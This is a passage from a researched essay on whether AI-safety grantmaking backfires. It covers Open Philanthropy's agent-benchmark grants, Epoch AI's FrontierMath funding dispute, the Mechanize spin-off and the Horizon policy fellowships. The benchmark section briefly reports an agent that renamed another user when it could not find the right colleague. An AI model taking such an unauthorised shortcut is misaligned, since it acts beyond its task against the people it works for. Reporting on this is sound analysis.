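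Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, felt torn but leaned positive. His view depended on what grantees did with the money. He thought funding a $5 million run to train a leading model in many different game environments would be bad, but smaller projects that adjusted existing models for less than about $1 million were probably good. Jonathan Uesato was positive about the programme and even more confident about tests for dangerous abilities, because they bear more directly on safety and less on general progress.

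Habryka's answer points to a limit of the survey. Respondents saw a one-page case for the programme and a four-page draft describing the sort of projects Cotra expected to fund, but they couldn't see any applications because there weren't any yet.

### How far the funder's role weakens the result

A commenter argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field. She chose the 47 people, began her request with "I want to launch", and knew who gave which answer. Anyone who might need a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason to be agreeable. Her husband, Paul Christiano, was among the 17 respondents who let her publish their names, although she had barred the testing group at his organisation from applying for the money.

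The result is fragile only if non-response and hidden doubts were both severe problems. If all 17 people who did not reply had opposed the programme, there would have been 18 opponents among the 47, and the 25 supporters would still have been a narrow majority. If instead the 17 had views like those of the 30 who replied, 13 of the 25 supporters would have had to be hiding their opposition for opponents to outnumber supporters. That is hard to believe, particularly as four people felt free to say they had no idea. But if all 17 were opposed, six supporters hiding their opposition would have been enough for a majority against the programme.

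No such calculation can limit the effect of how the respondents were chosen. Cotra tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from Soares's institute, and she invited respondents to name schools of thought she had missed, but none did. However, she wanted fairly senior people who had worked full-time on the risks of AI for years. Members of the public could not qualify, and few people who think AI safety work generally does harm would. Those who qualified had probably read many of the same arguments, and all of them received Cotra's. Although 25 of the 30 rated their own views as largely independent, people find it hard to notice an influence that everyone around them shares.

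The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that Cotra's view was common among her colleagues in the field, which was what she needed to know to rule out the curse, but it is weaker evidence that the view was right.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* describes a grant of $1,045,620 for work led by Karthik Narasimhan to test agents on software engineering. Its *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web Based Tasks* describes a grant of $547,452 for Graham Neubig's research on how well models do the online work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Its *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* describes a second Princeton grant, of $863,143, for testing how well AI does AI research. People most need to be warned about this ability, since agents that can do AI research could speed up everything else, but it is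 also the one a developer would most like to improve.

In 2024 a forum post complained that Narasimhan and Neubig were themselves developing agents. Narasimhan had written that his goal was to build intelligent agents, and Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company whose free AI agent, OpenDevin, was meant to develop software on its own. Open Philanthropy had foreseen something like this. At the webinar, one of its staff had said that grantees would put some effort into building a capable agent but spend most of it on measurement.

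One reply to the complaint argued that a funder can reasonably pay for someone's useful work even if their other work is harmful. The grant might subsidise the harmful work, or it might take up time the researcher would otherwise have spent on it. The reply also argued that a new benchmark causes little acceleration, because it mostly replaces other targets for developers that are about as good, but that it may add to public understanding in a way nobody else would have. That benefit depends on the benchmark informing people in ways that existing ones don't. The person who replied was mildly sceptical of this and expected most such benchmarks to be underwhelming.

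Neubig's group did produce a benchmark, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), and credited a grant from Open Philanthropy. They built an imitation software company, with internal websites and simulated colleagues, and gave agents 175 tasks. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of them, a result that need not change the mind of either a sceptic or a pessimist. One agent that could not find the right colleague to ask renamed another user instead. Xu and colleagues award partial credit, as Open Philanthropy had wanted, but they describe the tasks as fairly straightforward and lacked the resources to measure how well people do them.

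Most of the tests used the agent from Neubig's company, now called OpenHands. Although testing an agent is different from paying to improve it, the results gave its developers a list of faults to fix, including a welcome message that the agent could not close.

The effect of the Princeton grant is harder to trace. Narasimhan helped to create SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects and then runs tests on the result. It became the most popular benchmark of its kind. SWE-bench came out in October 2023, before the call opened, and Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* (2024) dates the grant to May 2024, so the grant deserves neither credit nor blame for SWE-bench. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which Narasimhan co-wrote, added about 600 tasks involving images and thanks Open Philanthropy.

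Two later papers also thank Open Philanthropy, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *SWE-smith* (2025) presents 50,000 tasks for training coding agents, and its creators used them to train a model that anyone can download. *CodeClash* (2025) presents a benchmark in which programs written by different models compete, and its creators hope others will use it to build self-improving agents. Neither paper identifies the grant. Both thank Narasimhan only for discussions, so the money may have come from elsewhere in Open Philanthropy's budget.

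If the Princeton grant helped pay for *SWE-smith*, money meant for measuring agents went into improving them. The effect may have been small, because other researchers were producing similar training data. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that models trained on SWE-Gym, an earlier and much smaller collection, did slightly better than models trained on *SWE-smith*.

Benchmarks and training sets for agents both need a piece of software, a task and an automatic check. Open Philanthropy's *University of California Berkeley Software Engineering Benchmark* describes a $739,866 grant, made under the same call, for a benchmark based on a framework by Koushik Sen's team that turns software projects into environments for testing agents. In 2025 Sen and others published R2E-Gym, which uses such environments to train agents. There is no evidence that the grant paid for R2E-Gym, but a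 funder who pays for a benchmark can expect someone to see its value for training.

### Whether anyone can now tell who was right

SWE-bench gives some idea of how strongly a benchmark can attract developers. According to Yang and colleagues, the best score on its most widely used subset rose from 3% to 43% in about a year. Some of that rise came from better models, which would have arrived without the benchmark, and some came from systems built around the test. SWE-bench uses Python tasks, and Yang and colleagues tried to run four leading systems on JavaScript tasks instead. One scored zero until the researchers adapted it, and two others needed so much rebuilding that the researchers left them out. A jump of 40 points on one benchmark can therefore overstate how much agents have improved at programming.

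Xu and colleagues found that agents did better at software engineering than at office tasks that most people would find easier. They suspect that developers concentrated on coding partly because prominent benchmarks measured it. They also point out that there is far more public code to train on than private office work. Their results can't separate the two explanations.

In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that it had introduced in 2024. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of the 138 problems it examined that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct answers. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines how far models have learned SWE-bench rather than memorised it. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites a note by the testing organisation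 METR whose title states that many passing solutions would not be accepted into the real software.

Faults like these reduce a benchmark's value as a warning more than they reduce the acceleration it causes. By the time OpenAI gave up on the scores, developers had used them to improve agents for more than two years. This is a worrying precedent for the benchmarks that Open Philanthropy did fund, though it doesn't show that the same thing happened with them.

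Cotra had hoped that benchmarks would convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and allow precautions that depend on what AI systems can do. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations said that these evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play", and offered more money to improve them. Anthropic's decision a year later to drop its pause pledge was only one company's choice, but it fits Soares's worry that people would measure the danger without a plan to act on it.

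To find out whether the 25 supporters were right, someone would have to estimate how much the $25 million sped up the arrival of capable agents and how much it improved people's decisions. Neither estimate could be precise, because companies were developing the same agents with far more money and other researchers were publishing their own benchmarks.

Parts of the argument would be easier to check. Open Philanthropy could ask the same 47 people, and some known sceptics, whether any benchmark it funded had changed their forecasts. It could also check AI companies' published reports to see which of those benchmarks the companies use to promote or train their models. If the sceptics had not changed their forecasts and companies were training on the benchmark tasks, the programme would look like a mistake. Habryka's condition is the easiest to check, since grantees know what they spent on training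 models.

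## Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

Benchmarks can speed up AI development, and so can the people who build them if they later join the industry. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and Open Philanthropy has been its largest donor since 2022. In April 2025 three Epoch researchers announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Mechanize has since sold training material to leading AI developers, and in September 2026 the press reported that Google had completed a deal to hire its staff.

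### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Epoch began work in April 2022. In a report for donors in early 2023, it described itself as a group of 13 people forecasting the development of transformative AI. It wanted to "enable better governance" by estimating when new developments would arrive and studying what could influence AI progress.

The table lists Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch, including those made under the funder's new name. The first three amounts come from the funder's pages, including Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) and Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI worldview investigations*. The next two come from Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) and Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025). Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. The remaining amounts come from Epoch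 AI's *Our Funding*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" about AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| February 2025 (April 2024 in Epoch's list) | $4,132,488 | General support over two years |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
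| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

Open Philanthropy filed the first five grants, which total about $13.3 million, under potential risks from advanced AI. It said Epoch's research would help people understand the pace of AI progress and forecast advanced AI and its economic effects, and it did not mention slowing AI down.

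By that standard Epoch did well, and the benefits of its work were visible. It built public databases of AI models, hardware and supercomputers, and its early paper on the computing power behind AI models became its most cited. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* also lists a tracker of large data centres, an index that combines many benchmarks into one measure of capabilities, and a page of benchmark results that was the most visited on its website that year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, has pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work, though he disagrees with both.

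The same research is useful to people who want AI to advance faster. Officials who want to regulate large training runs need to know what they cost, and so do investors who want to fund them. Epoch AI's clients have included the British government and the EU's AI Office, as well as Google DeepMind, xAI and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Epoch acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, and calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether that would be good for the world.

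### Who knew that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a private set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of them. Epoch did not tell the public that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Even then, Epoch did not say how much access OpenAI had.

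Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described its arrangement with OpenAI after critics complained in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It also had the solutions, except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

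Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder who would leave for Mechanize that spring, answered the critics online. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that he said Epoch had "made a mistake" and that its mathematicians deserved to know who might see their work. He said the contract had restricted what Epoch could disclose until around the launch of o3, which explains why the public did not know about OpenAI's funding. But Epoch says the contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so the restriction doesn't explain why many of them did not know. Sevilla later admitted that Epoch had told only the contributors who asked.

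Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not verify this, but withheld solutions allow a partial check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, for a later and harder set of 48 problems, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 and Epoch withheld the other 20. In two attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five whose solutions were withheld. It solved 25% of the problems with withheld solutions and about 11% of the others, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the solutions. This is weak evidence because the model solved only eight problems and the two groups may differ in difficulty.

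Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it may have used FrontierMath to find out which changes to its models worked. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did this or how much difference it made. The visible damage was to Epoch's reputation. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla wrote that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding before they took part, and to disclose it publicly. Sevilla added that Epoch would own any future benchmark and give AI companies equal access. Epoch continued to work for OpenAI, which hired it in 2026 to audit FrontierMath's data. Two months after the controversy, Open Philanthropy made a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath to pay for further testing and a tournament to measure how well human mathematicians did on the problems.

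Epoch says it approached several potential funders before reaching its agreement with OpenAI. If a donor with no stake in the results had paid for the benchmark, Epoch could have kept ownership of the problems. A funder that turns down such a project because it might speed up AI may leave an AI company to pay for it on worse terms.

### What Mechanize sells

Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil announced Mechanize in April 2025. They planned to produce simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would enable "the full automation of the economy". They described the potential market as the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Barnett had already left Epoch, and the other two planned to leave within a month or so. Epoch reposted the announcement and wished them luck. A fourth Epoch employee also left for Mechanize.

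Mechanize makes environments that resemble take-home tests for coding agents. In *What working at Mechanize is like*, Mechanize explains that each task contains instructions, enough time and computing resources to carry them out, and a program or set of criteria that grades the result. An AI developer can use the grades to measure a model or to train it. Mechanize sells the environments to "the leading AI labs" and does not train models itself. It has begun with software engineering, with tasks such as fixing bugs and adding features to existing programs.

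*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which had about 35 employees. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) adds that Google would license some of Mechanize's technology and hire many of its most talented staff. Both articles rely on a Business Insider report with four unnamed sources. In September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) relayed a later Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal to improve its AI coding, and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August. The $1.5 billion figure comes from the talks, so Google may have paid a different amount.

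### The argument over the founders' obligations

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics argued more carefully that safety donors had paid these researchers for years while they acquired skills, contacts and a reputation, which they were now using to accelerate AI. One critic compared them to a lawyer who trains at an environmental charity and then takes a lucrative job with a timber company.

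Barnett replied that no philanthropic money had gone into the company and that, as far as he knew, the grant supporting his work had never included a condition about slowing AI down. He also said that Mechanize did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from the founders' previous jobs. A critic pointed out that the word "meaningful" still allowed for some use. Nobody in the discussion produced evidence that Mechanize had used Epoch's materials, and Barnett objected that people were treating the accusation as credible anyway.

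His denial covers files and software, but the founders still had the knowledge they gained from years of studying what limits AI and what automation would be worth. While they were at Epoch, its newsletter published an essay arguing that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, and Barnett described Mechanize as a big bet on that view. Epoch's research may well have influenced Mechanize even if the company never used an Epoch dataset.

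Defenders questioned whether Epoch had ever been a safety organisation. They thought it existed to find out what was happening in AI, and that Open Philanthropy had received the research it paid for. They also said Mechanize's founders had been open about their views. Barnett had long disputed the usual arguments about AI risk, and one defender who had listened to several podcasts with the three men was confident that none of them accepted those arguments. If they believed that faster AI would make people richer and that the risks were overrated, starting Mechanize was consistent with what they had said.

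This defence is strong against the charge of deception but weaker as an account of what donors understood. Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on a forum where many readers worry about AI risk, and a donor could easily have taken "better governance" to mean making AI safer. The podcasts also came after most of the early grants. Still, Open Philanthropy employed professional investigators and was giving Epoch millions of dollars, so it could have asked the staff what they believed, though whether it did is not public.

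Some critics were more worried about how others would react to Mechanize. Those reactions could cause losses that would be harder to see than Mechanize itself. A forecasting group makes better predictions if its staff disagree with each other, so funders may get worse forecasts if they respond by supporting only groups whose staff share their worries. A group also learns more if people at other organisations speak to it freely, and researchers may keep useful information to themselves if they start to fear that a colleague will leave and profit from what they say.

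One commenter noted that governments often restrict the jobs officials can take for a period after they leave, but doubted that the AI safety field could enforce anything similar. Another suspected that people who talked about betrayal mostly objected to speeding up AI. A funder needs to consider the two complaints separately, because the founders may have kept every promise and still made the grants net-negative, or they may have treated donors badly without having much effect on AI.

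### Sevilla's replies and the proposal to return money

Sevilla stayed at Epoch but said that, on balance, he supported faster AI development. He had helped start the organisation to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of those risks as he learned more. He worried about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence, but he wasn't very worried about a violent takeover by AI. He said he had tried to be open about his views, but that he changed his mind often and explaining every change took time.

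He also gave a personal reason. Some of his relatives were old, and their health might depend a great deal on whether rapid economic growth arrived in 10 years or 20. He would not accept a 100-year delay to reduce the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would probably be dead by then. Some critics thought this gave too little weight to future generations. His defenders replied that most people care more about those they love, and that anything that benefited his relatives would also benefit everyone else alive.

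Sevilla said that his opinions were not Epoch's. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?*, he wrote that its staff disagreed about whether faster AI would be good, and that Epoch was not meant to be "a company incubator". He pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He added that Epoch might negotiate a fair price with departing staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

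Anyone who blames Epoch's funders for Mechanize should also give them some credit for Apollo. In both cases the funders' responsibility depends on what the founders would have done without Epoch. According to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, Besiroglu had been a research scientist at MIT and Barnett a data scientist at the forecasting platform Metaculus, so neither depended on Epoch for a career.

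A commenter suggested that an organisation whose views change might have to return unspent donations or pass them to another charity. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so in 2025 it may still have been spending donations from people who expected it to hold different views. The commenter did not claim that Epoch had changed enough to owe anyone a refund, and accepted that donors might have received the research they wanted.

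The rule would probably have recovered little. If Epoch had spent the $6.9 million grant evenly over the 30 months from April 2023 to September 2025, and its views had changed decisively at the start of 2025, it would have had about $2.1 million left for the remaining nine months. Returning that money would not have taken away the skills the Mechanize founders had already gained. It is also hard to tell when an organisation's views have changed if its director often revises his opinions and its staff disagree.

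A refund rule could also discourage research organisations from changing their minds, or from admitting that they had. This would be particularly damaging for Epoch, since people rely on it to follow the evidence. Shorter grants would reduce the money at stake without requiring refunds, but they would give funders more power over grantees and make it harder to keep good staff.

### Why the departure was visible but its effect was not

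Most people who leave safety organisations for AI companies attract little attention. This case drew attention because three researchers with a known funder left together, announced a company, and said publicly that they wanted full automation "as soon as possible". If they had quietly taken separate engineering jobs at Google in 2025, their influence on AI might have been similar, but few people would have connected it with a grant.

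Observers could see the founders leave and customers, and eventually Google, take an interest, but they could not see how much sooner advanced AI would arrive as a result. Mechanize also had competitors. Fleet, another seller of training environments, went from $1 million to more than $60 million in annualised revenue within about a year, according to The Information. If Mechanize had not existed, its customers could probably have bought much of what they needed elsewhere, though perhaps later or at lower quality.

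The price Google was considering doesn't settle the question either. Google was trying to catch up with rivals in AI coding, so the deal could be worth a lot to it without improving the best available systems. The deal could still intensify race dynamics by putting pressure on those rivals.

An estimate of the acceleration would have to combine several quantities that no one has measured. The figures below are invented to show how quickly the uncertainty grows.

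| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration caused by all sellers of training environments | 30 days | 180 days |
| Mechanize's share | 5% | 20% |
| Part that rivals would not have supplied | 10% | 75% |
| Part that depended on the founders' time at Epoch | 20% | 80% |
| Acceleration attributable to Epoch | 43 minutes | 21.6 days |

Multiplying the values in each column gives a high estimate 720 times the low one, although the two values in any row differ by at most a factor of eight. Better information about Mechanize's sales would narrow only the range in the second row, leaving the counterfactual rows on rivals and the founders' careers as uncertain as before.

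Epoch's funders have continued to support it. The October 2026 grant alone is larger than everything Open Philanthropy had given Epoch before that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose organisers had set up a panel to consider grants that might do harm, also lists Epoch among its 2026 recipients. These funders may have counted Mechanize as a harm and decided that the value of Epoch's research outweighed it, or they may have considered only the research.

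## Policy fellowships, funder reputation and lost credibility

Epoch lost some trust by keeping quiet about OpenAI's funding, which mostly hurt Epoch itself. But lost credibility can also hurt groups that did nothing wrong. An official who decides that people worried about AI are a lobby in disguise may stop listening to all of them. Something like this may have happened after journalists reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists in congressional offices. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's main donors stopped funding several kinds of work, partly because defending it took too much of their energy. The donors could see the criticism, but not the good that the dropped projects would have done.

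### What the Horizon fellowships produced

Open Philanthropy started the fellowships because it thought US government policy would shape how AI and biotechnology affected society. It invited applicants to gain experience of policy work and find out whether it suited them. In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for the first group, to cover running costs and grants to fellows and some of their host organisations. The consultants who ran the programme then founded a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to continue it. Fellows receive training and then work for up to two years in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows inside government.

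Congress has few staff who understand AI. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, argued that government offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

The visible benefits of policy fellowships are easy to count. In a job advertisement from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 placements since 2022, including some in the White House, and was preparing 35 more fellows, its largest group yet. By that summer, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) described to students a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Founders Pledge notes in its donor evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy work.

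It is harder to find out what the fellows changed. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) contains some of the best evidence, because its reporter asked the fellows' employers. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on policy related to a law on semiconductors and science, and that the committee had since hired the fellow full-time. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with his plan to license AI companies.

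Those offices had a reason to be modest, since voters expect senators to make their own decisions. Horizon has a similar reason. Proof that its fellows had rewritten a bill would be excellent evidence of impact, but critics could also use it to show that a donor was buying influence. Politico reported near the top of its exposé that the three senators on whom majority leader Chuck Schumer relied for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow at the time. Horizon could have opened a report to donors with the same fact as evidence of its impact.

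### The charges and the replies

Some of the critics in Politico's reporting objected to what the fellows might believe. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared a focus on human extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and other harms AI was already causing. She also thought licensing would protect the few companies able to comply, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

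Others objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. He called the programme a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

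The ties included the grant to OpenAI, Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic and Karnofsky's marriage. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, also sat on Anthropic's board. The two deals therefore harmed a separate training scheme years later by making it easier to describe as corporate lobbying.

Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He denied that money motivated anyone involved, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Both men pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress, also pay for fellows in Congress.

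The reply about screening is true but incomplete, because a programme that recruits people for their interest in a subject can attract many believers without testing anyone's beliefs. Open Philanthropy had designed the scheme for people interested in the long-term effects of AI, or with relevant experience or expertise. A 2022 document added that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, but that it did not expect them to hold any particular worldview.

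The charge that the fellows served AI companies is weaker than it looks, at least on licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June, so a fellow who promoted it would have been backing one company's position against the other's. Stretton's objection still applies, because it covers a funder's policy goals as well as its finances.

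Horizon and its funder handled questions about money badly. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first grant, because the figure was still changing. Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings have since disclosed part of the answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 alone. Levine and Zwetsloot withheld a figure that was going to become public anyway, which gave critics another thing to accuse them of hiding.

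### How the accusation spread

Within days, Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Politico had not used the word "covertly", and had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold the story and called the billionaire involved "left-wing". In friendlier coverage that November, The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) profiled Horizon as an attempt to build a supply of public servants who understand technology.

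Similar criticism resurfaced after Donald Trump returned to office. Roytburg (2025) reported that Trump's AI adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from the effective altruism movement. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* again discussed Horizon by name. In 2026 *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a partisan campaign group, claimed that the fellowships had "embedded" sympathetic staff in Senate offices and several federal departments.

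These attacks are not independent findings. The Examiner, for instance, reprinted a quote Stretton had given Politico two years earlier. Two sets of opponents with nearly opposite aims also used the same facts about who paid whom. In 2023 the main worry was that the network would help the leading AI companies by distracting Congress from rules that would bind them, whereas Sacks later accused it of turning people against AI.

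### Opposition that would have arisen anyway

Many opponents of AI regulation had reasons that did not depend on Horizon. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* collects reports on Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. A group connected to the fund launched a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy while states were debating their own rules. Companies and investors would presumably have spent this money to avoid differing state laws even if no Horizon fellow had worked in the Senate.

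The movement's reputation had other problems. Politico introduced effective altruism as the cause that the disgraced Sam Bankman-Fried had made famous. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-funded groups linked to the movement. Even in Politico's article, the episode that looked most secretive did not involve Horizon. A researcher at RAND, a think tank, had shown a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. It said the researcher made the request because the document was not final.

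Horizon's growth is some evidence against serious damage. If offices had come to see its fellows as a donor's agents, Horizon should have struggled to place them, yet it was preparing its largest group more than two years later. But each fellow needs only one willing office, and the total doesn't include the offices that refused. The damage may also have fallen on other AI safety groups, whose lost meetings would not appear in Horizon's figures.

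Horizon could learn more from its own records if it logged which offices turned fellows down, and compared the trend with TechCongress, which offers something similar with different backing. Suppose that half of the offices each programme approached were willing before October 2023. Afterwards 35% would take a Horizon fellow and 45% a TechCongress fellow. The part of the fall specific to Horizon would be

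(50 − 35) − (50 − 45) = 10 percentage points,

and the other 5 points would reflect something that affected both, such as a general cooling towards outside fellows. This method would understate the harm if the article had also made offices warier of TechCongress.

An experiment could separate distrust of the fellowships from distrust of the donor. Researchers would send congressional staff the same briefing on AI risk, each with a randomly assigned description of its author. One group would read that the author came to Congress on a fellowship funded by Moskovitz's foundation, a second would read that the author worked at a think tank funded by the same foundation, and a third would read nothing about funding. If the first two groups trusted the briefing less than the third, and by the same amount, the donor would be the problem, and closing the fellowships would not help much. Staff are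 busy, and their survey answers may not match how they treat a colleague, but the experiment would cost very little compared with $30 million.

Without evidence of this kind, one can say only that the fellowships probably did not create the opposition, but did give opponents names, offices and salaries to cite. Those details could have made a general suspicion of billionaires much more persuasive, or had little effect.

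### Why Good Ventures left several causes

Most of these articles were referring to Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one area. It would also stop expanding into new causes for the time being. It explained that working on so many things had stretched it too thin, because each one took its leaders' time and energy. The announcement did not mention reputation. The foundation, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, which was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work.

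When people questioned Moskovitz online, one critic suggested that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that the real issue was work that might hurt the couple's public standing or seem weird in ways that caused problems for them. Moskovitz at first called this basically right and added that such work also caused problems for the wider movement. He later withdrew the answer because readers had reduced it to public relations. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all scarcer than money. Some of the attacks he was tired of came from effective altruists, who he felt would fight harder the more he explained.

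Moskovitz gives an example of donors being blamed for what their grantees do. In 2019 the couple's philanthropy supported a group that later backed Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city held him responsible, and a public clarification helped only a little. He had once proposed giving money to an independent organisation that would choose the grants itself, so that he could disclaim its choices. His team told him that critics would blame him anyway, and he thinks they were right.

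Acceleration has so many contributors that nobody is held responsible for it, whereas people blame a public embarrassment on the richest person with any connection to it.

### What the dropped projects might have done

Good Ventures published no list of the areas it would stop funding. Grantees and others in the discussion named work on wild animals, on farmed shrimp and insects, and on whether digital minds could matter morally. Moskovitz said he was choosing to disclose less because any detail gave critics more to attack. The lack of detail also made it harder for other donors to find the abandoned projects and for anyone to estimate what had been lost.

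Staff at Rethink Priorities, a research group, reported that Good Ventures had supported much of their recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another foundation agreed to fund their insect research through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. One commenter considered stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter among the most cost-effective ways to help animals, and said it had become fundable only because earlier donors had tolerated strange ideas. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation had lost Good Ventures' support, argued that the odd projects had attracted the people and donors behind much of the movement's success. He had a stake in the matter, but other donors' choices give his claim some support.

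Counting each dropped project at its full value overstates the loss. Open Philanthropy's staff said that money from the dropped animal projects would go to other work on farmed animals. If a shrimp project would have done 10 units of good and its replacement does 7, the loss is 3, and it may be smaller if another donor funds the shrimp project. The founders' time is also limited. If a $200,000 grant takes as many of their hours as a $20 million grant, they may be right to drop the smaller one even if it does more good per dollar. Good Ventures accepted that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities "on the table", but it had no way to check how large they were, because a project that never happens produces no results.

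It is easier to judge how much protection the cuts provided. A commenter pointed out at the time that most of the hostile press was about AI risk and Bankman-Fried, and hardly any was about shrimp. Moskovitz agreed that the attacks would continue, but thought fewer targets would mean fewer attacks. The later articles about Horizon and AI regulation were about work he had kept funding.

Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff said this mattered little, since they could refer such groups to other donors and the real shortage was of good proposals. Habryka answered that people don't start organisations they expect the main donor to avoid, which would make the refusals partly responsible for the shortage. If he was right, the refusals may have left the field with fewer Republican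 allies when Sacks and others began attacking it. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider research on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work, case by case.

### Drug approvals and refused grants

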